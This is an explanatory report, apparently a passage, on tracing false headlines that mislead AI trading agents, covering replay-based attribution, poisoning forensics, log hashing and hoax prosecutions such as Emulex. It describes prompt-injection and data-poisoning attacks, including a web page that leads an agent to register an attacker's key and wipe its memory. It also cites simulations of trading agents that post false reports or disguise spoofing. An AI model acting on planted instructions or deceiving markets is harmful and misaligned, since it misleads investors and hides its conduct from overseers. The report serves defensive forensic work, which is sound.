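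Rizvani and colleagues say an attacker could alter a headline at the publisher (for example, through a dishonest editor), on its way to the trading system, or at a news vendor. Comparing copies from the publisher's archive, the vendor and the trading firm would show where the text changed.

Investigators should also check who sent the item. A digital signature is a code that the sender computes from the text with a secret key. Anyone can check it with the matching public key, and the check fails if even one letter has changed. Most news items have no such signature. Emails often carry one for the sender's web domain, but whoever controls a domain can sign for it, so investigators also have to check that the domain belongs to the company. The fake Vinci release came from a domain that did not. Checking the sender would not have exposed the false White House report, because it came from the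 Associated Press's own account.

### Replaying the decision

Finding a false headline in the log does not show that it affected the trade. Suppose an agent sold 500 shares after reading 20 headlines. To find out which headlines mattered, investigators rerun the agent, changing only the headlines and keeping everything else the same, including the prices, memory and settings. If the agent uses tools, they give it the recorded tool outputs instead of live ones.

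A language model may give different answers to the same input, so they first run the decision 50 times with all 20 headlines. Then they remove headline 1 and run it another 50 times, put headline 1 back and remove headline 2, and so on. That makes 1,050 runs in all. The results might look like this:

| Headlines given to the agent | Runs in which it sells, out of 50 |
|---|---|
| All 20 | 45 |
| All except headline 7 | 5 |
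| All except one of the others | 41 to 48 |

A headline's effect is the share of runs that end in a sale when all headlines are included, minus the share when that headline is removed. For headline 7, the effect is 90% − 10%, or 80 percentage points.

To judge the smaller differences, investigators need to know how much the results vary by chance. If the agent sells with probability p in each of n runs, the typical chance difference between two sets of runs is

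√(2 × p × (1 − p) / n)

With p = 0.9 and n = 50, this is 0.06, or three runs out of 50. With 19 other headlines to test, a drop of six runs for one of them would not be surprising, so investigators might ignore any drop below nine. If they ran each test only once, about two of the 19 harmless headlines would appear to have changed the decision.

Investigators also have to define what counts as a changed decision. Wang and Saxena ignored small changes in the stop-loss price, which would otherwise have inflated their success rates. They also ran their trials with a setting that removed nearly all randomness. Investigators should use the setting the trading system used when it made the decision, even if its answers then vary more and they need more runs.

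Removing a headline also shortens the input, which can itself affect a model's answer. Replacing headline 7 with a harmless one of the same length helps check for this.

Even a clear result does not prove that headline 7 caused the actual sale, because the agent sells in 90% of runs with the headline and in 10% of runs without it. If the headline never prevents a sale, the chance that it caused this one is (90% − 10%) / 90%, or about 89%. A true profit warning could produce the same figures, so investigators need to establish separately that the headline was false.

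### When two false headlines have the same effect

Suppose headlines 7 and 12 both falsely report that the company's chief executive was arrested, and either one alone would make the agent sell.

| Headlines removed | Runs in which the agent sells, out of 50 |
|---|---|
| None | 45 |
| Headline 7 | 44 |
| Headline 12 | 43 |
| Headlines 7 and 12 | 5 |

Removing one headline at a time would wrongly suggest that neither affected the decision. Removing every possible pair would reveal them, but testing all 190 pairs would take 9,500 runs.

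Testing the headlines in groups takes fewer runs. The search described here is a simplified version of a method that Wang, Zou and colleagues (2025) introduced in *TracLLM*. Investigators split the 20 headlines into four groups of five and give the agent one group at a time. Headlines 6 to 10 and 11 to 15 lead to many sales, so they keep these two groups, split each in half and test the four halves. After four rounds, only headlines 7 and 12 remain. The search takes 16 tests of 50 runs each, or 800 runs.

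The investigators had to decide in advance how many groups to keep, and they chose two. If the attacker had planted five copies of the false input, the search would have found only two. The investigators would have noticed that they had missed some because the agent would still have sold after they removed those two from the full list.

Testing groups by themselves fails when false items work only in combination. Headline 7 might falsely name a retailer as the company's largest customer, and headline 12 might report that the retailer is bankrupt. Neither alone gives the agent a reason to sell. *TracLLM* deals with this by using the Shapley value, a measure from game theory. The program adds the groups in many random orders and calculates

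contribution = average of (chance of a sale after adding the group − chance before)

If either headline is enough to trigger a sale, the first one raises the chance of a sale from 10% to 90% and the second adds nothing. If the agent sells only when it reads both, the first adds nothing and the second raises the chance by 80 points. In both cases, each headline adds an average of 40 points, while harmless headlines average near zero.

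The researchers prove that the search finds every responsible text in both situations if it keeps at least as many groups as there are responsible texts. The proof assumes that the same input always produces the same answer, so it holds only approximately for an agent whose answers vary between runs.

### Faster methods, and what they were tested on

*TracLLM* compares tracing methods on questions that people had typed into Google. For each question, a small open model received 50 texts, up to five of which contained an invented fact that was usually enough to mislead it. Each method then flagged five texts as suspect. Wang, Geng and colleagues (2025) later tested their own method on the same data in *AttnTrace*.

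| Method | Suspects that were false texts | Seconds per answer |
|---|---|---|
| Remove one text at a time | 24% | 32.5 |
| Give the model one text at a time | 87% | 1.8 |
| Shapley value without group search | 82% | 152.2 |
| *TracLLM* | 89% | 144.2 |
| *AttnTrace* | 96% | 8.5 |

Removing one text at a time did poorly, which shows how much redundant false items can matter in practice. Giving the model one text at a time did almost as well as *TracLLM* in about an eightieth of the time, but it should do much worse when false texts work only in combination.

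*AttnTrace* is faster because it does not test how the answer changes. A language model computes attention weights, numbers that indicate how strongly each word it writes draws on each word it has read. The method scores each text by averaging the weights of its five most influential words or word fragments. Several false texts with the same message would split the attention between them, so the method repeats the calculation on 30 random selections, each containing 40% of the texts, and averages the scores.

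Companies such as OpenAI do not let outsiders see these weights. The researchers therefore traced answers from closed models, including GPT-5, by feeding the same texts and answers to a small open model. When there were three false texts per question, this method found 97% of the false texts given to GPT-5. Removing the five suspected texts reduced the share of answers that matched the attacker's from 42% to 4%, which was also the share without an attack. In a trading case, investigators would likewise need to replay the original model to confirm which texts influenced it, because the open model's weights show only what influenced the open model.

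An even simpler method is to ask the model which texts it used. In the *TracLLM* tests, 74% of the texts the model named were correct when the attack used invented facts, but only 22% were correct when it used instructions planted in long documents. The model was small, and a larger one would probably do better. But an attacker can also plant instructions to name the wrong text, so an agent's own explanation is at best a starting point for an investigation.

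*Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents RAGForensics, a method that uses a language model to classify texts one at a time by whether they push towards the wrong answer, whether or not they are true. The program removes the texts it flags, retrieves more and repeats this until only harmless ones remain. It then runs the original question again. If the wrong answer remains, the researchers conclude that the model answering the question was at fault. The method classified 97.4% to 99.6% of texts correctly, using one model call per text.

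This method would work badly on the 20 headlines because many honest headlines can support a decision to sell, whereas hardly any honest text in the tests supported the wrong answer. The judge would flag a true profit warning along with the false report of an arrest. Zhang and colleagues also limit the method to attacks that aim at one particular answer, so it would not suit cases where the attacker only wants the agent to trade erratically.

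*AgentTracer* (Yao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that traces planted instructions through an agent's logs. It works backwards from a suspicious action and looks for steps that the user's request did not authorize. In one example, a user asks an agent to copy some software, and a web page makes the agent also register the attacker's access key and clear its own memory. In 94% of cases, the program found where the instructions had entered, even though the logs also contained 9,000 unrelated actions. But an agent that sells because of a false report does what its owner authorized, so there may be no unauthorized step to find.

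A false input may also have entered much earlier, in a model's training data. *Poison Forensics* (Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2022) presents a program for finding it. The program groups training examples by their effect on the model, then approximately removes the effect of one group at a time. If the model still makes the error, that group did not cause it. Over 98.4% of the examples the program flagged were poisoned, and it found over 96.8% of the poisoned ones. The researchers stress the first figure because a wrong result could lead to a false accusation.

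The method requires the complete model and all its training data. A trading firm that built its own price predictor would have both, but a customer of OpenAI or Anthropic would not. *Beware What You Autocomplete* (2026) extends this kind of tracing to AI coding assistants, linking malicious suggestions to the files used in a model's later training.

None of these researchers tested their method on trading decisions. Shan and colleagues used image recognition and malware detection, and the others mostly used questions, summaries and office tasks. In *AttnTrace*, the closest test to a trading agent involved an agent that works with medical records.

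### When replay fails

Investigators may be unable to replay a trade on the model that made it, because AI companies retire old models and sometimes update a model without changing its name. Customers cannot keep a copy of a model that runs only on the provider's computers. A newer model is a poor substitute. In Wang and Saxena's tests, fake panels of technical indicators often misled GPT-4o-mini but never the larger GPT-4o, so replaying a GPT-4o-mini trade on GPT-4o could wrongly rule out a fake panel as the cause. A firm that uses an open model can avoid this problem by storing the model file.

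Tool use also makes an agent harder to replay. Without the false headline, the agent may search for something it did not look up at the time, so the log will not contain the result. Investigators can supply an archived result if one exists, but this makes the replay less exact.

A firm may also refuse to hand over its software, which can be its most valuable asset. As a compromise, the firm could run the replay on its own computers while investigators choose the inputs and watch. The investigators would still need to check that the firm was running the version that made the trade.

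Logs can also be false. A firm that lost money through its own bug would have a motive to insert a fake headline afterwards and blame an attacker. To guard against this, logging software can give each entry a hash, a short code calculated from the entry's contents and the previous entry's hash. Changing an old entry changes every later hash. The firm could recalculate the whole chain, so it would also have to send the latest hash every day to an outsider, such as an exchange. This would expose later changes but not an entry that was false when the firm wrote it. *From Agent Traces to Trust* reports that few of the works surveyed describe any such protection.

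The attacks in *Fake News, Real Crashes* are harder to investigate because the text is ordinary. Wang and Saxena describe their false items as sentences that an editor would publish without a second look. Replay can still show that the agent sold a company's shares because of a report that the company's chief executive had been arrested. To show that the report was false, investigators need evidence from outside the log, such as police records. They may never find evidence that disproves a vague rumor about a bank's finances.

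### Comparing logs from many firms

One firm's log may contain hundreds of items that could explain a sale. If many firms sold at the same time, investigators can look for items their agents had in common. But nearly every agent will have read the day's biggest stories, so investigators also need logs from agents that did not sell. Epidemiologists trace food poisoning the same way, by asking both sick and healthy guests what they ate.

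Suppose investigators have logs from 400 agents that owned the same share, of which 300 sold:

| Item | Sold, among agents that received it | Sold, among agents that did not |
|---|---|---|
| True story about interest rates | 290 of 386 (75%) | 10 of 14 (71%) |
| False report about the company | 285 of 295 (97%) | 15 of 105 (14%) |

Almost all the sellers had received both items, but only the false report distinguishes them from the agents that did not sell. The 15 agents that sold without receiving it may have reacted to the falling price. The first agents to sell are the most informative, because the price had not yet moved when they decided.

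The comparison could still mislead, because the 295 agents might all use one data vendor that sent them something else at the same time. Investigators could test this by replaying a sample of the agents' decisions without the false report. The combined result would also be more certain than any single replay. If 300 agents sold and the replays suggest that 100 would have sold anyway, the report caused about 200 of the sales, even if investigators can't identify which ones.

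Different firms may also receive the same story in different words, or only as a score a vendor calculated from social media posts. Firms could share hashes of the texts they received without revealing the rest of their data, but hashes match only if the texts are identical, so this would miss a rewritten story. Investigators would then need the texts themselves and, for scores, the posts the vendor used.

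Regulators are best placed to collect these logs. FINRA can require its member brokers to hand over records, and the SEC can inspect registered brokers and investment advisers and subpoena others in a formal investigation. National regulators in the EU have similar powers when they investigate market abuse, and regulators in many countries have agreed to exchange evidence. An American regulator could use the Consolidated Audit Trail to find accounts that sold early, then request decision logs from the traders behind them and from a comparison group.

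Firms would find it harder to pool logs among themselves. The logs could reveal customers' data and the firms' strategies, so confidentiality duties, privacy law and competition law may all restrict sharing. An independent body could collect the logs under contract and tell the firms only which items their logs had in common. When private customers use AI agents to trade, AI providers that no market regulator supervises may hold the most useful records. Investigators would need the customers' consent or a legal order to get them.

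## Identifying the attacker and proving intent

Replays and decision logs may show that a false report caused 200 sales, but not who wrote the report or why. To hold somebody responsible, investigators need to make four findings, each supported by its own evidence.

| Finding | Typical evidence |
|---|---|
| The information was false when it appeared | A denial backed by records, or the genuine document |
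| It caused the trades | Arrival times, replays, and a comparison with traders who did not receive it |
| A particular person planted it | Email, login and phone records, payments, witnesses |
| That person meant to mislead traders | Messages, a disguised identity, trades made in advance, a confession |

Investigators may establish some of these and not others. In the Vinci case, they could show that the press release was false and had lowered the price, but they never found its author. At the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Symposium on Federal Sentencing Policy for Economic Crimes and New Technology Offenses* (2000), Robert Khuzami, then a federal prosecutor in New York, described a case in which he knew who had posted a fake press release about an alliance with the internet company AOL. Ten minutes of talking to the man made it clear that he had only wanted to fool a friend with whom he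 argued about the share. The man had not traded, and Khuzami left the matter to the civil authorities.

### Emulex: from an email to a brokerage account

Until August 2000, Mark Jakob worked at Internet Wire, which distributed companies' press releases. According to the SEC (2000), he sold short 3,000 shares of Emulex, a maker of network equipment, on August 17 and 18 at an average price of $80. A week later the price was above $113, and he faced a loss of more than $97,000.

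On the evening of August 24, somebody calling himself Ross Porter emailed Internet Wire a fake press release saying that the SEC was investigating Emulex, that the company's chief executive had resigned and that its reported profit was really a loss. Internet Wire published it at 9:30 the next morning, and a news service repeated it at 10:13. According to the SEC's *Defendant in Emulex Hoax Sentenced* (2001), 2.3 million shares changed hands in the next 16 minutes and the price fell from $103.94 to $43. Emulex temporarily lost $2.2 billion in market value. Nasdaq halted trading at 10:29, after the company had exposed the hoax, and the shares closed at $105.75.

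Investigators traced the email to a computer at El Camino, a community college near Los Angeles. Its wording suggested that the sender was an insider. As Richtmyer (2000) reported in *FBI nabs Emulex suspect*, the sender knew Internet Wire's procedures and claimed that its sales department had already reviewed the release. According to News On 6 (2000), Internet Wire's staff told investigators that Jakob, who often talked about trading, had studied at El Camino. The SEC then obtained his trading records from his broker, Datek.

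Those records fit the hoax closely. While the price was low, Jakob bought back the 3,000 shares he owed, for a profit of more than $54,000. Within three minutes he bought another 3,500, which he sold on the next trading day for a profit of more than $186,000. A short seller who believed the release might well have bought back the shares he owed, but he would have had much less reason to buy more and bet on a rebound.

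The FBI arrested Jakob six days after the hoax. According to the SEC (2000), a judge froze his assets that afternoon and ordered him not to destroy computer records. In December he signed a plea agreement admitting that he had staged the hoax to recover his losses, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Emulex Hoax Suspect Set to Plead Guilty* (2000). Until then, the evidence of his intent had been circumstantial. He went to prison for 44 months. In the SEC's civil case, he also had to pay a penalty of $102,642 and give up about $353,000, which covered his profits, the loss he had avoided and interest.

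### The SEC's X account: from a phone number to a hired helper

Jakob wrote the false report, sent it and traded on it himself. The people who took over the SEC's account on X divided the work, and prosecutors have publicly identified only one of them.

In January 2024, investors were waiting for the SEC to decide whether to allow exchange-traded funds that hold bitcoin. At 4:11 p.m. on January 9, a post on the agency's social media account announced that it had approved them. The chairman, Gary Gensler, denied this from his own account at 4:26, according to the SEC (2024). Bitcoin rose from about $46,730 to just under $48,000, then dropped to around $45,200 after the denial, according to Fortune's *Alabama man pleads guilty to role in SEC social media account hack* (2025). The SEC approved the funds the next day, so an investigator who checked only whether the announcement came true would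 have missed the hoax.

Within two days, the SEC and its phone company had worked out that the attackers got into the SEC's X account through a SIM swap. In a SIM swap, an attacker tricks a phone company into moving someone's number to a new SIM card, then uses that card to receive the codes for resetting passwords. The account had no second login check because X had switched it off at the SEC staff's request six months earlier and nobody had switched it back on.

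A SIM swap carried out in a shop leaves evidence. The indictment in *United States of America v. Eric Council Jr* (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia) describes how Council used a false identity card at an AT&T store in Huntsville, Alabama, to get a SIM card for the SEC's number. He bought an iPhone at a nearby Apple store to receive the reset code, passed the code to an accomplice, and later returned the iPhone for cash. The phone company would have a record of when and where the number moved, and Apple would have records of the purchase and refund. Council had also photographed the code with his own phone, according to *Alabama Man Sentenced in Hack of SEC X Account* (U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Columbia).

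The indictment and the official press releases do not identify the record that first led agents to Council. In June 2024 the FBI searched his apartment and found a fake ID card, a card printer and a laptop. Somebody had used the laptop to search for "SECGOV hack" and for signs that the FBI was investigating a person. Council pleaded guilty in February 2025. In May a judge sentenced him to 14 months in prison and ordered him to forfeit $50,000, about what he had admitted earning from SIM swaps.

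Council's accomplices wrote the false post and paid him in bitcoin, according to the Justice Department's *Alabama Man Sentenced to 14 Months*. BeInCrypto reported that prosecutors had not named or charged any of them when the judge sentenced him. The U.S. attorney's office said the plot was meant to manipulate the price of bitcoin, but the indictment alleges that the group wanted to make money from SIM swaps and does not mention any bets on the price. Council's crime was conspiracy to commit identity theft and access device fraud, so prosecutors could convict him without proving that anybody meant to move the market.

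### Following the money

When investigators do not know who wrote a false report, they can look for people who profited from it. At the 2000 symposium, officials described a group that allegedly made about 97% of the purchases of NEI Webworld, a nearly worthless stock, at around 12 cents a share. The group posted false merger reports over a weekend, and on Monday the price reached $15. Cam Funkhouser of NASD, the predecessor of FINRA, had his staff find out who was selling. The sales came from about five accounts, including several new ones in California and one abroad. Investigators then traced the posts to a university library.

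They had to hurry because trades at the time settled in two or three days, after which the foreign account holder could have moved the money out of reach. Trades in American shares now settle after one day.

After a false report that lowers a share price, investigators look for short sales made before the report and closed as the price fell. They also look at put options, which give their holder the right to sell a share at a set price. Suppose an option to sell at $50 costs 20 cents while the share trades at $52. If the share drops to $45, the option is worth at least $5. An attacker who spent $2,000 on such options could make about $48,000, so a burst of buying in cheap options about to expire deserves attention.

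An attacker may spread these trades over several accounts, some of them in other people's names. Investigators can link the accounts through shared addresses, devices or bank transfers. Even Jakob, who traded under his own name, had money at three brokers and a bank, according to the Los Angeles Times (2000).

Crypto payments can link an attacker to hired helpers. Blockchain records do not include the owners' names, so investigators follow the coins until they reach an exchange that has checked its customers' identities. In principle, they could trace the payments Council received back to the people who hired him, but the indictment alleges that the group used laundering techniques to hide where such payments came from.

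The people who profit most from an attack did not necessarily carry it out. Investors lost as much as $110 million in the Emulex hoax, according to the Los Angeles Times, and Jakob's profit was about 0.2% of that. Much of the rest presumably went to people who happened to buy near the bottom. John Stark, who ran the SEC's internet enforcement office, said at the symposium that his agency had never sued day traders who merely joined in such price moves. He thought they lacked scienter, the legal term for an intent to deceive.

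### Why a well-timed trade proves little

Suppose 20,000 innocent accounts traded a share shortly before a hoax, and 2% of them happened to sell short and buy back at a profit when the price fell. Then 400 innocent accounts made suspicious trades. If the attacker did the same, each of the 401 accounts has about a 0.25% chance of being the attacker's, based on timing alone.

Evidence that has nothing to do with timing can narrow the search. Suppose that 5% of the innocent accounts are less than a month old, and that the owners of 1% regularly use the computer network from which the attacker sent the hoax. On average, only 400 × 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.2 innocent accounts would match on all three counts. If the attacker's account is certain to match, the chance that a matching account belongs to the attacker is

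1 / (1 + 0.2) = 83%

If there is only an even chance that the attacker traded at all, this falls to 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.2), or 71%. The calculation also assumes that the two further facts are unrelated. If the network belongs to a college where many students have just opened their first brokerage account, more innocent people will match.

According to a news report on the Information Security News mailing list, officials in the Emulex case looked at Jakob's trades only after the email had made him a suspect. They were therefore checking one person's trades rather than picking the most suspicious out of thousands. If only 2% of innocent traders would have made such trades, finding them in his account was strong evidence.

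### When there is no money to follow

Some hoaxers make no profit. Gary Hoke, who forged a Bloomberg story in 1999 about a takeover of his former employer, PairGain, did not sell his shares in the company. The man charged over a fake profit warning from the telecoms company Lucent in 2000 had bet against its shares but closed those bets before he published the warning. Khuzami conceded that he was not sure of the man's motive. Prosecutors do not have to prove a motive, although juries like to hear one. To show intent, Khuzami pointed out that the man was an experienced day trader who knew what a profit warning does to a share price. The man had also posted under a slight misspelling of the name of a respected commentator on Lucent.

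In such cases, looking for someone with a grudge may be more useful than looking for a financial motive. Stark estimated that three out of four investigations into online smears of a company led to an employee, an angry spouse or someone else with a grievance.

An attacker who wants to cause disruption does not have to trade and may be abroad. Lawyers quoted in Blockworks' *SEC’s bitcoin ETF tweet fiasco may end in fraud charges, lawyers say* expected that a foreign or state-backed hacker would be difficult to extradite and try. For the same reason, the FBI could not arrest the two Syrians charged over the Associated Press tweet. Agents could arrest Council because his part of the SEC plot had to be carried out in person, at a shop in Alabama.

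A state can also refuse to hand over records, trade through front companies or plant clues that point to another country. Intelligence agencies may still work out who was responsible but be unwilling to reveal their methods in court. A government can impose sanctions on weaker evidence than a conviction requires, and the public may be unable to check the accusation.

### Error, rumor, malfunction or ordinary selling

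Before accusing anybody, investigators have to rule out explanations that involve no attacker. Each would leave different records.

| Explanation | What the records should show |
|---|---|
| Honest error | A genuine source that somebody misread, no disguise, and a prompt correction |
| Rumor | Several earlier versions of the story, with no clear origin |
| Software fault | Bad orders from one firm, which a replay reproduces even with correct data |
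| Ordinary selling | Sales that began before the report or came from traders who never received it, and similar falls in related shares |
| Deliberate deception | An invented document or a disguised sender, sometimes with trades prepared in advance |

The false tariff headline of April 2025 shows how hard it can be to choose between these explanations. Somebody may have honestly misunderstood Hassett's interview, but prices began to rise before the earliest known post, which fits a rumor already going around trading desks. Messages the desks sent before that post might settle the question, if the firms kept them.

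Investigators also have to judge the intent of each person in the chain separately. The Bloomberg journalists who published the Vinci release made a careless but honest mistake, while the person who wrote it meant to deceive.

Investigators can prove that somebody planted a false report and still overstate the harm it did, because other causes may have moved the price too. Lucent's shares fell 4% after the fake profit warning, by Richtmyer's account, but technology shares in general fell that day. If comparable companies had lost 3%, the hoax would account for only about one percentage point of Lucent's fall.

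### When an AI system invents the report

Suppose an owner gives an AI agent a brokerage account and a social media account, and tells it to make money. The agent buys shares in a company, posts a false report that the company is being taken over, and sells after the price rises. Login records would quickly lead investigators to the agent, but its owner never told it to lie.

Simulations suggest that this could happen. *The Agentic Regulator* (2025) describes a model that learned to spoof and to disguise its spoofing as ordinary market making. *Exploring Sentiment Manipulation by LLM-Enabled Intelligent Trading Agents* (2025) simulates a trading agent that writes social media posts with a language model, and predicts that real agents will soon use such posts to push up prices, whether or not their owners intend it.

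American law is hard to apply when an AI agent posts false information that misleads trading systems. Rauterberg (2025) explains in *How Artificial Intelligence Will Shape Securities Regulation* that manipulation requires both scienter and a manipulative act, either of which may be difficult to prove for some AI systems. If the owner ordered the lie, the agent was only a tool, and the instructions it received are evidence of the owner's intent. If the owner had seen earlier false posts and let the agent continue, prosecutors or the SEC could argue that this was reckless, which American courts often accept as enough in civil fraud cases. An owner who neither wanted nor expected the lie is much harder to convict.

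Proving intent is not much easier when the owner is a company. Mondaq's *Agentic AI and the Looming Problem of Criminal Scienter* points out that a company's criminal liability depends on the wrongful intent of particular employees. It adds that an AI agent has no intent in the usual legal sense, and that investigators could not examine its intent even if it had any, because its reasoning is mostly opaque.

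Investigators can test what a false post depends on, so the point about opacity goes too far. They could replay the agent's decision 50 times with the shares in its account and 50 times without them. If it invents a takeover 45 times when it owns the shares and twice when it does not, the lie serves the trade. If it does so equally often in both cases, the post looks more like something a language model would ordinarily make up. Investigators may also find in the logs that the agent had read the false report elsewhere and believed it. This evidence would not prove that a person meant to deceive anyone, but it could show whether the owner had been warned.

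Lawyers disagree about how far the law has to change. Ropes & Gray's *Enforcement Attorneys Analyze AI's Impact on Financial Markets and Trading Regulation* (2026) summarizes an article on how existing bans on securities fraud and wire fraud might apply, with proof of intent as a key difficulty. Davis Polk partner Joe Hall argues in *Agentic AI and securities law* (2026) that the law of manipulation assumes an actor who intends to mislead the market, and that AI agents directly threaten this assumption. In a companion article, he calls on Congress to act. In a comment to the CFTC on prediction markets, Cline (2026) proposed "upstream scienter", which, as the name suggests, would mean looking for intent earlier, among the people who built or deployed the system.

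European law already requires less proof of intent. In the Vinci case, it was enough that Bloomberg should have known the release was false. A court could similarly ask whether an agent's owner should have known that the agent was publishing falsehoods, but it would first have to decide that the owner, rather than the agent or its developer, counted as the publisher.

A rule that depends entirely on intent favors owners who avoid finding out what their agents do. Making owners liable for every false post would remove that advantage, but would also punish those who took care and could not inspect their vendor's model. A duty to test agents, limit what they can publish and keep logs seems more workable. American brokers already have a comparable duty to control their orders, and the SEC penalized Knight Capital for breaching it without having to show that anyone at the firm meant to disrupt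 the market.
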